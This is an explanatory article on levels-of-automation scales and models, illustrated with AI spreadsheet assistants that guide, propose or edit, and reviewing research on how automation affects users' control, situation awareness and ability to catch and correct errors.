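# Levels of automation in AI assistance and their effect on user control

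## What a level of automation is and what it means to be in control

A level of automation describes how much of a task a machine does and how much control its user keeps. Engineers and psychologists have been developing scales of these levels since 1978, mostly for pilots and operators of industrial plants. The best-known scale has ten levels. Now that ordinary software includes generative AI, the same scales also apply to people using spreadsheets, word processors and code editors. The concern is still largely that when a machine does more of the work, its user may be less able to direct the work, follow it and correct it.

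### One request at three settings

A user has a sales table open in a spreadsheet and asks the built-in assistant to sort it and colour the quantities above 40 in column C. The colouring task comes from an experiment in *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025). The assistant could handle the request in at least three ways.

When the assistant is set to guide, it explains the steps and the user makes the changes. It says where to find the sort command and that the colour comes from a conditional formatting rule, an instruction to colour every cell that meets a condition. The rule needs a range (column C) and a condition (greater than 40). Google suggests prompts of this kind for Gemini, its assistant in Google Sheets, including a request for a lesson in conditional formatting.

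At the propose level, the assistant works out the sort order, range and rule, shows them to the user and waits for approval. For example, when a user asks Gemini to highlight certain values, it shows a preview card with the details of the action and changes the sheet only after the user clicks "Apply".

In edit mode, the assistant sorts and colours the workbook, then reports what it did. Copilot in Excel opens in this mode by default, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*. Users can switch to a plan mode, which drafts an approach for them to confirm, or to a chat mode, which does not change the workbook.

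Now let the assistant lose the condition on the way and apply the colour to the whole sheet.

When the assistant only guides, the user sees the mistake as a bad instruction, such as to select the entire sheet and fill it with yellow. The user can catch it before any cell changes and instead select column C and add the condition. Someone new to spreadsheets may well follow the instruction anyway and turn the sheet yellow, but they will have a fair idea which step to go back to because they have just performed each one.

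When the assistant proposes a change, the user has to read the card that describes it. If the card shows the range as A1:F200 instead of C2:C200, the user can see the mistake and decline or reword the request. But if the card shows only "Apply conditional formatting", even a careful user could approve the change without knowing the range is wrong.

When the assistant edits, the file has already changed by the time the user hears about it. The user has to check the sheet as well as the assistant's message, which may describe the request ("quantities above 40 highlighted") rather than the result. A bad sort is much easier to miss than a sheet that has turned entirely yellow. If the assistant reorders column C without moving the other columns, every quantity may sit beside the wrong customer in a table that looks tidy.

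The user then has to repair the mistake. Gemini's "Undo" button works only until the user makes further changes. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* points users to undo and to earlier versions of the file, and warns that once they save Copilot's changes, everyone with access can see them, including people editing at the same time. A colleague may have copied the numbers into a report before the user reverses the changes. Undoing the whole request may also reverse a correct sort along with the faulty colour.

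### Automation, levels, copilots and agents

Definitions of automation differ in how much of a function the machine must perform. The definition in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US aviation regulator's design standard, requires "independent accomplishment" of a function that a human used to carry out. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in the textbook chapter *Automation*, use an older and looser definition, in which the machine may "partially or fully" accomplish any function that a person could conceivably perform. The looser definition suits office assistants better, because an assistant that guides the user takes over finding out which menus to use, even though it does none of the sorting.

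*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a paper in the journal *Ergonomics*, uses "level" to mean the degree of human and computer control. This combines how much work the machine does with how much say the person keeps, but the spreadsheet example shows that the two can change separately. An assistant that moves from guiding to proposing takes on a good deal more work, because it now has to find the range and write the rule. Moving from proposing to editing adds very little work, but the assistant no longer waits for the user's consent before making the change.

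A level of automation describes an action more than a product. For example, Anthropic's Excel add-in for its Claude models edits workbooks directly, but it asks the user to confirm risky operations and warns before overwriting existing data. It can therefore switch between making changes and proposing them within a single task.

A copilot is a generative assistant, built into an application, that suggests or makes changes while the user leads the work. The metaphor implies that the assistant ranks below the user, and *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, states that "the co-pilot is not the pilot". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) accordingly places copilots at the lowest of its five levels, where the user does the long-term planning and the software helps on request.

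An agent plans and carries out many steps itself between the user's messages, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Some writers use the word more broadly. Hornbæk and colleagues apply it to any automation technology capable of doing things on its own, which would include most copilots. Product names are a poor guide to whether a system is an agent. Copilot in Excel works as one in edit mode, where it draws up a step-by-step plan, carries it out in the workbook and checks the outcome.

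### Control, understanding and correction

People use "being in control" to mean three different abilities. User control, in the strict sense, is the ability to decide what the assistant does, redirect it while it works, and stop it. Understanding is knowing what the assistant did, why, and what state the work is in now. Correction is noticing a mistake and fixing it, by hand or through the assistant.

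A user's abilities to understand, intervene in and correct an assistant's actions often increase or decrease together, but not always. A user who has never heard of conditional formatting can have full control over whether to click "Apply" without knowing what it will do. An assistant that edits the file in under a second and then lists every cell it changed, with its reasons, keeps the user well informed but gives them no chance to intervene. Users can sometimes correct a change they hardly understand, since one click on "Undo" clears a yellow sheet whether or not they know how it turned yellow. They can also see exactly what happened but be unable to undo it because they have typed in twenty new rows since.

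The ability to notice an error is also separate from the ability to repair it. A misaligned sort in a table is hard to notice, though easy to repair in the first minute. If an agent mails the faulty table to a customer, the user may notice at once but be unable to recall it.

Hornbæk and colleagues write that a system that performs many functions can leave users feeling less in control, but that a designer can avoid this by keeping users aware of what is going on and able to act at any point. They add that automating even a single function can take away users' sense of having done something themselves, as when a video game's aiming aid is so generous that players stop crediting their own skill. A questionnaire can measure how much control users feel they have, but finding out whether they could have stopped the assistant requires examining the software.

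In human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, situation awareness means knowing the current state of a task, what it means and what will probably happen next. People can lose this awareness when work is automated. For the sales table, it includes knowing whether the yellow comes from a rule or a fixed fill. If it comes from a rule, a quantity that rises from 39 to 41 tomorrow will turn yellow automatically, but with a fixed fill it will stay white.

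A person who stops following an automated task is out of the loop, and is then slow to take it over. Communications of the ACM describes pilots who had not kept up with what the autopilot was doing and didn't know enough to step in when the flight went wrong. An office worker is in a similar position after coming back from lunch to find that an agent has made forty changes to a workbook, including a bad one.

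Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not report it. A user shows automation bias by reading "quantities above 40 highlighted" and sending the file off without looking at the table.

### Level, capability and reliability

A system's capability is what it could do, while its level of automation is how much it does without the user, and designers can set the two separately. Feng and colleagues build their framework on this distinction, defining autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. On that definition, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a much weaker one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. Excel has separate menus for capability and level of automation. Microsoft says users with the right subscription can switch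 the underlying model between Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, and they can also choose between chat, plan and edit mode.

Other scales tie autonomy more closely to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues in which greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible. It also observes that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because capability only limits which levels are possible. An assistant that cannot write a formatting rule cannot apply one, but within the limits of what it can do, the level is a choice. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a proposal for governing agents, takes a similar view. It sets a highest permitted level of autonomy for each grade of capability, and the capability assessment informs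 the level allowed but does not determine it.

Reliability is how often the automation does its part correctly, and a capable system may still be unreliable. Suppose an assistant colours the right cells in a table on 80 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9 per cent, but the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Researchers call these measures pass@k and pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. A high pass@k shows that the assistant can do the job, but a user who wants the table done every Monday without checking it needs a high pass^k. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats this consistency as one part of reliability, along with robustness, predictability and safety, and found that reliability had improved more slowly than capability.

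Differences in reliability can easily be mistaken for effects of level. Suppose users make fewer errors with an assistant that proposes edits than with one that makes them. If the proposing assistant also found the right cells nine times in ten, and the editing assistant five times in ten, the result is very weak evidence about the effect of proposing rather than editing. Differences in interface design can be mistaken for effects of level too. A preview that tints the affected cells and a one-line text preview both wait for approval, so they are at the same level, but the tint gives the user a much better chance of catching the whole-sheet error.

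The question is therefore whether a higher level, by itself, weakens control, understanding and correction. There was reason to expect this well before generative AI. The 1999 *Ergonomics* paper examined the idea that intermediate levels keep the operator involved, and so improve situation awareness and reduce out-of-the-loop problems. But according to the textbook, a system can do a great deal and still keep its user informed and able to act. The answer determines what a designer should do about the yellow sheet. If the level itself causes the problem, the designer should automate less and accept slower work. If the cause is unreliable assistants and uninformative previews, the designer can fix those without changing the level.

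## The ten-level scale and the four-stage model

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors listed six abilities in which people surpassed the machines of the day, such as judgment and improvisation, and five in which machines surpassed people, such as quick responses and repetitive work. De Winter and Dodou explain in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011) that the list, taken literally, assigns each function to whichever side performs it better. Fitts and his co-authors cautioned, however, that nobody could foresee what future machines would do.

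An assistant that writes a formatting rule and waits for approval does not fit such a list, because it shares the function with its user. The best-known description of shared work is in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). It reviewed how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and graded the computer's share of a decision on ten levels.

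Engineers at the time were adding computers to these arms because divers were reaching the limits of depth and skill, and nobody could yet build a robot that did one-off seabed jobs by itself. One experimental system at MIT, SUPERMAN, could take a nut off a bolt once its operator had recorded the movements. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go and repeated the steps. The operator could take over at any point by pulling on a control stick or pressing a stop button.

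### Where authority changes hands

| Level | What the computer does | What say the person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out an action that the person has already worked out | Every decision |
| 2 | Works out the options | Chooses an option and starts the action |
| 3 | Works out the options and recommends one | Free to choose a different one |
| 4 | Settles on one action | Does it or leaves it |
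| 5 | Settles on an action and carries it out if the person agrees | Approval before action |
| 6 | Announces an action and carries it out unless the person objects | Plenty of time to veto before the action |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Notice only afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | No notice without asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its own rules call for a report | No assured notice |
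| 10 | Determines whether to act at all, and whether to report | No assured notice, and no say over whether the job happens |

Up to level 4, the person must start any action. At level 5, the computer starts the action but needs the person's approval to carry it out. Gemini's preview card in Google Sheets works this way.

A level 5 assistant acts only if the user approves, while a level 6 assistant acts unless the user objects in time. If a level 5 assistant asks to colour column C of a spreadsheet while its user is at lunch, the column is unchanged when the user returns. A level 6 assistant would announce the change, allow plenty of time for an objection, say half an hour, and then make it. Both users could refuse, but the level 6 user would have to be at the desk before the time ran out.

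At level 7 the user can no longer prevent an action and can only correct it afterwards. Copilot in Excel is roughly at this level in edit mode. Levels 8 and 9 give the computer the same authority over the workbook and differ from level 7 only in what the user is told. A developer could move an assistant from level 8 to level 7 by adding a report that always appears, without changing what the assistant does to the cells. So the lower part of the scale mostly grades user control, while levels 7 to 9 grade the information users need to understand the computer's actions.

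The FAA design standard calls for automation that keeps its user informed of its mode, intent, function and output. Levels 8 to 10 do not guarantee that information. The standard also calls for manual override, except when the user has too little time to decide.

The scale also leaves out the size of the job. A user who approves one coloured column and a user who approves a plan with forty changes are both at level 5, though the second hands over many more decisions with one click. Automation can increase because the user gives broader, more abstract instructions, even if every action still needs approval.

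### The 1978 report and the shorter version

Most people who cite the scale know it from a more briefly worded list that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens printed in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). The two lists have the same number of levels and run in roughly the same direction, but they describe slightly different things.

In the 1978 report, each level is a small work process. Kaber and Endsley (1997) write in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* that Sheridan and Verplank built the levels by assigning five functions to the person or the computer: "gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells". At level 5, the computer gets the options and selects one, the person approves it, and the computer starts the action. At level 7, the computer gets, selects and starts, and then tells the person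 what it did. The 2000 list shortens each process to a phrase about the computer's output, such as suggesting one alternative or acting if the human approves, and no longer shows every step that leads to that output.

The shortening also changed some of the levels. At level 1 of the original 1978 list, the person makes every decision and a machine carries it out. That makes sense on the seabed, where the operator cannot reach a bolt by hand. At level 1 of the 2000 list, the computer offers no assistance, and the human both decides and acts. Someone who picks "Sort" from a spreadsheet menu is at level 1 of the 1978 list but not of the 2000 list, because the computer helps by moving the rows.

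The two versions of the scale can also differ at the middle levels. An assistant that works out several chart types and recommends a bar chart is at level 3 in the original. In the 2000 list, an assistant narrows the choice to a few options at level 3 and suggests a single one at level 4, so the chart assistant could count as either.

The change at level 6 matters more for control, because the person has plenty of time to stop the action in the 1978 version but only a restricted time to veto it in the 2000 version. A five-second countdown before an assistant re-sorts a large workbook would fit the 2000 wording but hardly the 1978 wording, since five seconds is not enough to check the range being sorted.

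Both forms of the scale are still in use. PetroWiki, the Society of Petroleum Engineers' online encyclopedia, has a "revised" scale in which a machine carries out the actual operation at the first level. An article for air traffic controllers on SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, has a table in which the computer offers no assistance at the first level. The article places the decision aids then reaching controllers' workstations at levels 2 to 5. Anyone comparing "level 3" systems from different studies therefore has to check which form each study used.

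Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the level descriptions. Shneiderman (2020) proposed grading automation and human control separately. The 2000 paper kept the ten levels but used them for a narrower purpose.

### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman and colleagues divide the work that a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and implementing the action. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The ten levels mainly describe the decision stage.

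Hospital equipment can automate all four stages. A monitor that flags an abnormal heartbeat automates information gathering, and a program that combines symptoms into a diagnosis automates analysis. Another program may recommend a treatment, and an infusion pump can deliver it. Doctors can use a different amount of automation at each stage. They might use a fully automatic diagnosis and choose the treatment themselves, or diagnose the patient and let a program choose the drug.

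The levels within a stage don't have to resemble the ten-level scale. In the last stage, for example, one photocopier might leave the user to sort the pages by hand, another might sort them, and a third might sort and staple them. The three machines don't differ in how they choose an action, because the user has already chosen to make copies.

In this model, a system's profile gives its level of automation at each stage. The profiles below are for two versions of the spreadsheet assistant, one that proposes changes and one that makes them.

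| Stage | Work on the sales table | Proposing version | Editing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reading the cells, headings and existing rules | High | High |
| Analysing information | Finding the quantities and seeing which exceed 40 | High | High |
| Choosing an action | Settling on a sort order, a range and a rule | Medium: waits for approval (level 5) | High: goes ahead and reports (level 7) |
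| Carrying out the action | Sorting the rows and colouring the cells | High, once the user approves | High |

The versions differ at only one stage, so a designer who finds that users cannot keep up with the editing version can give them back the choice of action without making them read the cells or write the rule. If the same assistant were set to guide, the last row would drop to manual.

A profile also helps locate mistakes. Suppose the sales table has 400 rows and the assistant reads only the first 200. Its analysis of those rows may be perfect, and the preview card may accurately show a rule for C2:C200. The user could refuse the rule, but it looks sensible, so they approve it. The assistant made the mistake while gathering information, two stages before the approval. To catch it, the user has to know how long the table is, or the card has to show that the assistant did not read every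 row.

A single number is especially poor at describing an assistant that automates only the early stages. For example, an assistant might read the whole workbook and outline every quantity that looks like a typing error, but offer no correction. It does a lot of gathering and analysis, yet it belongs near the bottom of the ten-level scale because it suggests no action. In the four-stage model, its profile would be high for the first two stages and manual for the last two. A designer who wants to save the user work but leave the decisions alone might well want this profile, which the ten-level scale can't specify.

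### Choosing the levels

The 2000 paper presents its model as a way to decide what to automate and how far. Designers first choose a provisional level for each stage they might automate. They then consider how those levels would affect the person, adjust them, and evaluate the result for reliability and the consequences of errors. They may have to repeat these steps several times, since a change that solves one problem can create another.

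The primary criteria are effects on the person, including mental workload, situation awareness, loss of skill, and complacency, which is trusting the automation so much that one stops checking it. Parasuraman and colleagues put these first because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can give them new things to coordinate. Someone who no longer sorts the sales table may have to supervise a sorting assistant, which is a different task and can go wrong in different ways.

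Kaber and Endsley contrast this kind of planning with a technology-led approach, in which designers automate whatever the computer can do and leave the rest to the person. The leftover tasks may be fragmented and hard to train anyone for. In an office, they might be approving previews, answering the assistant's occasional questions and fixing whatever went wrong.

The FAA's standard is stricter than the 2000 model. It allows automation only if it improves the system's performance without reducing human involvement, situation awareness or the person's own performance. Taken literally, this would exclude many useful tools, because almost any automatic sort reduces the user's involvement in sorting. The 2000 model lets designers accept some loss at one stage if the gain is worth it. This is more realistic for office software but leaves more to the designers' judgment.

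Reliability and the cost of wrong decisions and actions are among the secondary criteria. A rough calculation shows how they can change the level. Let p be the chance that the assistant makes a mistake, c the time it costs to deal with a mistake that gets through, and q the share of mistakes that the user catches in the preview. Ignoring the time spent rewording a rejected request, approval prevents an average loss of p × q × c per request. If reading the preview takes time t, the approval step saves time when

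t < p × q × c.

Suppose the preview takes 20 seconds to read, the user catches three quarters of the mistakes, and a mistake that gets through takes ten minutes to repair. If the assistant is right 80 per cent of the time, approval saves an average of 0.2 × 0.75 × 600 = 90 seconds of repair, so the version that proposes edits is clearly better. If the assistant is right 98 per cent of the time, approval saves only 9 seconds, and the user would save time by letting it edit directly. But if the workbook feeds a report that goes to customers, and a mistake takes two hours to repair, approval saves 108 seconds and is worthwhile again. The assistant's capability and the wording of the request may be identical in all three cases.

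The calculation's weak point is that it treats q as fixed. Kaber and Endsley note that complacency usually arises with highly reliable automation, so a user who has approved fifty correct previews may barely read the next one. In the customer-report case, the approval step is no longer worthwhile once the user catches fewer than about 14 per cent of the mistakes. At that point the user has formal authority over every edit but very little practical control. A designer who has applied the secondary criteria may therefore need to return to the primary ones, because a more reliable assistant may justify a higher level of automation but may also make the user a worse checker.

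For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues recommended high automation for gathering and analysing information, provided the automation proved reliable, and much less for decisions where an error carried a high risk. A cautious designer of a spreadsheet assistant could follow the same pattern by letting it read and analyse freely and edit a private draft without asking, but requiring approval before it changed a shared file. The assistant's levels of automation would then depend on the file it was editing as well as on the product.

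### Who generates the options

Mica Endsley and David Kaber divided the work differently in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. They wanted levels that would suit air traffic control, piloting, advanced manufacturing and the remote control of machines. In all of these, people have several goals at once, several tasks compete for their attention, and time is short.

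Their taxonomy has four functions. Monitoring is scanning displays to see what state the system is in. Generating is coming up with options or strategies, selecting is deciding on one of them, and implementing is carrying it out. Kaber and Endsley list who performs each function at each level:

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
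| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
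| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

In batch processing, a person decides what to do and the computer carries it out. In the MD-11 airliner, for example, a pilot can choose a speed, heading or altitude and leave the autopilot to hold it. A recorded spreadsheet macro works similarly.

Compared with the four-stage model, this taxonomy puts most of the gathering and analysis of information under monitoring, and splits the decision into generating and selecting options. The split is useful because a person can keep the choice while losing influence over the options. With decision support (level 5), the assistant might suggest sorting by quantity or by date, and the user could add "by region" and pick that. In a rigid system (level 7), the user has to pick from the assistant's own list. The FAA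 standard warns that such a user is stuck if none of the automated options fits the circumstances.

A preview card with only "Apply" and "Cancel" is close to a rigid system that offers one option. If the user can edit the range on the card before applying it, the assistant is closer to decision support. Both cards require approval, so the ten-level scale of 1978 would put both at level 5, although the second gives the user much more control.

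Supervisory control (level 9) and full automation (level 10) differ only in monitoring. At both levels the computer generates options, selects one and implements it, but at level 9 the person still watches and can step in, while at level 10 the person takes no part. Which level applies therefore depends on the person's behavior as well as the software. An editing assistant that shows each change as it makes it is at level 9 while its user watches the screen. If the user leaves for a meeting without changing any settings, the work proceeds much as it would at level 10.

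Each of the four functions can be assigned in three ways, which gives 3⁴, or 81, possible combinations. For their table, Endsley and Kaber chose ten that suited the capabilities of people and computers in their fields. No row describes an assistant that generates options and leaves all the implementing to its user, which is how the spreadsheet assistant works when set to guide and how people mostly use chatbots. Level 4 comes closest, but there the computer shares the implementing.

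Endsley and Kaber built the taxonomy partly to test people at all ten levels in one simulation. They found that the effects depended heavily on which function the computer took over. The level numbers alone would not have predicted this, because a higher level does not always give the computer more of every function. From level 3 to level 4, the computer begins to share in generating options, but the person takes back part of implementing them. From level 7 to level 8, the computer takes over selecting an option, while the person regains a share in generating them.

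### Ranking whole systems

Researchers sometimes need to say which of two systems is more automated, for example to combine experiments from cockpits and control rooms in one analysis. They can do this by ranking the systems' profiles by degree of automation. The ranking rests on three postulates, all of which assume that everything else about the systems is equal:

1. A higher level within a stage is more automation.
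2. Automation at a later stage is more automation than automation at an earlier one.
3. A combination of higher levels and more automated stages is therefore more automation.

Under these postulates, the editing assistant has a higher degree of automation than the proposing one, because they match at three of the four stages and the editing assistant is higher at the third stage, choosing an action. An assistant that recommends a correction also ranks above one that only analyses the figures at the same level of automation, because recommending is a later stage. Under the third postulate, an assistant that analyses, chooses and edits at high levels ranks above one that only does a little analysis.

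The result is an ordinal scale. It ranks the guiding, proposing and editing assistants from least to most automated, but it does not show whether the gap between guiding and proposing is as large as the gap between proposing and editing. An average of the ranks would therefore mean very little.

The postulates don't settle how to rank two systems when one has a high level at an early stage and the other has a low level at a later stage. For example, the assistant that finds every suspicious quantity in the workbook suggests nothing, while another might do no analysis but offer a short menu of possible charts. The error-finder's higher level counts in its favour under the first postulate, but the chart menu supports a later stage, which counts in its favour under the second. Ranking them would require deciding how much analysis is worth one step of help with choosing an action.

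Any such exchange rate would rest on its inventor's assumptions, because nobody has measured what the stage weights should be or shown that the step from low to high is the same size at every stage. For example, a scheme could give a low level 1 point and a high level 2, then multiply the points by a weight for the stage. If analysis has a weight of 1 and choosing an action has a weight of 3, the error-finder scores 2 and the chart menu scores 3. If the weight for choosing is 1.5 instead, the chart menu scores 1.5 and the order reverses.

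Endsley and Kaber's batch processing and shared control pose the same difficulty. Batch processing fully automates implementing, whereas shared control partly automates it and also helps generate options. They are levels 3 and 4 on the scale, but the postulates don't establish which ranks higher. Analysts who use degree of automation therefore have to leave such pairs unranked, which discards comparisons a designer may care about.

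SAE International's levels of driving automation, the best-known descendant of the ten-level scale, give a car's driving system a single number from 0, where the person does all the driving, to 5, where the system can drive anywhere a person could. At level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must supervise throughout. At level 3, the system does all the driving under limited conditions, and the driver must be ready to take over on request.

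## What happens to people when the automation fails

Level 3 driving depends on the driver being able to take over after a long period of inactivity. Operators of chemical plants and power stations were in a similar position by the early 1980s, and *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why they might take over badly. Much of the later research on automation failures starts from that explanation. Experiments have supported parts of it, but there is less evidence for it than its reputation suggests, especially for experienced professionals.

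### What automation leaves people to do

Designers who see the operator as slow and unreliable try to automate as much of the job as they can. But as Bainbridge observes, they can't automate the tasks they don't know how to specify, so the operator keeps those. The operator also has to watch the automatic controls and take over if something goes wrong. The remaining work can easily include the hardest parts of the old job.

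Taking over is hard partly because manual skills fade. When experienced operators raise the temperature of a process, they make few adjustments and it climbs smoothly. Beginners overshoot, correct too far and leave the temperature swinging around the target. Experts who have spent years watching automatic controls may do the same. They will also struggle to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own corrections. And since people mostly take over when something unusual has happened, they need more skill than usual.

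Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves largely by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned the process by running it manually, and that later operators would not have that experience.

Even an operator with perfect skills has to know what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from automatic controls immediately must make the first decisions with very little information. An office worker who comes back from lunch to find that an AI assistant has made forty changes to a workbook has the same problem, but usually has more time to deal with it.

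People are bad at monitoring automation. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much either, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

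Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. If a company automates a decision because the computer makes it faster or better than a person can, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Spreadsheet users have the same problem when they have to approve an assistant's formula that they could not have written themselves.

Bainbridge suggests some simple remedies. If a process is cheap and easy to stop, the automatic controls should stop it, so that nobody has to take over in a hurry. Pilots cannot stop an aircraft in the air, so they need regular practice, using a realistic simulator for skills that require fast reactions. Plant operators could get practice by controlling the process by hand briefly in each shift. Automatic controls should also fail obviously, because a gradual decline is hard to spot. But no simulator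 can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, and the most successful automation may require the most training, since its operators get the least practice on the job.

*From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review in the journal *Human Factors*, calls a similar problem the "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more autonomous and more reliable, its operators know less about what is going on and are less likely to be able to take over. There are two causes, since operators have less to do when a system is highly automated and less reason to pay attention when it is highly reliable. An experiment can separate them by changing the level of automation while holding reliability constant.

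### From passive monitoring to a slow takeover

Kaber and Endsley describe how people become less able to handle faults when a computer takes over a process they used to control. Their job becomes watching the computer and accepting or rejecting its actions. Because they no longer plan or act, they take in less about how the process is changing. If the computer is usually right, they may also stop checking it. When a fault occurs, they notice it late, and they may not know which correction to make or may have forgotten how to make it.

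NASA-hosted slides on the psychology of automation failures distinguish noticing that something is wrong from understanding what is wrong. Someone who sees an alarm immediately can still spend minutes working out its cause, and a louder alarm would not help them do that.

In one of Kaber and Endsley's examples, an engine on a Boeing 747 over the Pacific gradually lost power. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot did not notice. When the autopilot stopped compensating, the aircraft went out of control and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. Bainbridge had warned that automatic controls can camouflage a fault by correcting for its effects until they no longer can.

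Another of their examples is the Northwest Airlines MD-80 that crashed at Detroit in 1987. The crew tried to take off with the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed, in the wrong position. A warning system should have alerted them, but it did not work, and they had not checked for themselves. Only one person on board survived. This is automation bias, and it can happen at a very low level of automation, as it did here with a system that only gave warnings.

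Gawron (2019) compiled 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, and about 58 per cent of them involved crews who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. These cases show that trained professionals have these problems outside the laboratory. But the list leaves out flights on which a crew took over without difficulty, so it cannot show how often takeovers go wrong. It also cannot show whether they go wrong more often at higher levels of automation, which requires comparing people who do the same task at different levels.

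### Experiments that take the automation away

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) was an early comparison of levels of automation. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. At the first of five levels, they had no help, and at the second, the system gave advice. At the third, the system decided with their consent, at the fourth, it decided unless they vetoed it, and at the fifth, it decided alone.

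After the expert system failed, people who had been using it took longer to decide than people who had worked manually, and the delay was greatest after full automation. They could still report what they had seen, but they understood it less well. Perceived workload did not differ between the levels, so the slower decisions are hard to attribute to tiredness or overload. Many researchers took the result as support for intermediate levels of automation, which seemed to keep people involved while giving them some help.

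Kaber and Endsley's test of their ten-level taxonomy produced less clear results. Thirty students had to select and eliminate coloured boxes that moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students also had to plan. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation cut out three times at random and left the student in manual control for a minute.

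While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when the computer shared in generating strategies, although this is a higher level in the taxonomy. The level of automation had almost no overall relation to performance during the failures, and awareness tended to be better at the higher levels. Two experiments from closely related researchers therefore had conflicting results on whether more automation harms awareness.

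Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, separated the stages of automation more clearly. They trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system normally kept oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions within limits by itself. When a fault set off an alarm, the student had to identify the cause and order the right repair, then control the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair.

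The researchers divided the students into four groups of 14. One group always worked manually, and the other three each had a different aid. All the students worked through five 40-minute blocks. The aids were available only in the middle three, so the first and last blocks show how well each group worked manually before and after the aids were available.

| Aid | What the aid did | Time to identify a fault | Time the oxygen was out of range | Students who followed a wrong diagnosis |
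|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 seconds | 142.5 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Advice | Also listed the actions needed | 28.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Action | Also carried out the actions, once the student approved | 20.9 seconds | 103.1 seconds | 5 of 14 |

While the aids worked, more automation helped. All three aided groups diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91 per cent in the manual group. The action aid, the only one that did any of the controlling, was the fastest and kept the oxygen under the best control.

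Taking the aids away harmed performance much less than Bainbridge's argument might suggest. In the last block, all three groups diagnosed faults faster than they had at the start and about as accurately. The aids made a difference only to how long the oxygen stayed out of range. On that measure, students who had used the analysis or advice aid had improved considerably since the first block, while those who had used the action aid had become slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues describe this evidence as weak.

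Lost practice is probably enough to explain it. For two hours, the analysis and advice groups had controlled the oxygen by hand whenever there was a fault, while the action group had watched the aid do it. The action group could still work out what was wrong, so it still understood the system and had missed only the practice at manual control.

Wrong advice caused more trouble. Near the end of the fourth block, the aids gave an incorrect diagnosis for the first time. The researchers had warned the students that the aids were imperfect and told them to check every diagnosis, but 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the incorrect one. Thirteen of the 14 students in the manual group diagnosed the same fault correctly.

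Eleven of the 18 students who missed the mistake had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. They had spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the mistake, and seem to have looked at the evidence without taking it in. In an office, an AI assistant's log showing that the user opened a preview and scrolled to the bottom is likewise weak evidence that the user checked it.

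The share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between the aids. But with 14 students in each group, the gap between 36 and 50 per cent is only two people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The action group did, however, skip more checks than the other groups on the most complicated faults, where students had to try out control actions to confirm a diagnosis.

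Other experiments have found that wrong advice does more harm when an aid recommends an action than when it only describes the situation. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to respond to ice on the wings or tail. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids improved the pilots' decisions when the information was right, but when it was wrong, the pilots did worse than they would have without an aid, even though the movement of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended an action. Rovira and colleagues (2007) found a similar pattern in military command decisions.

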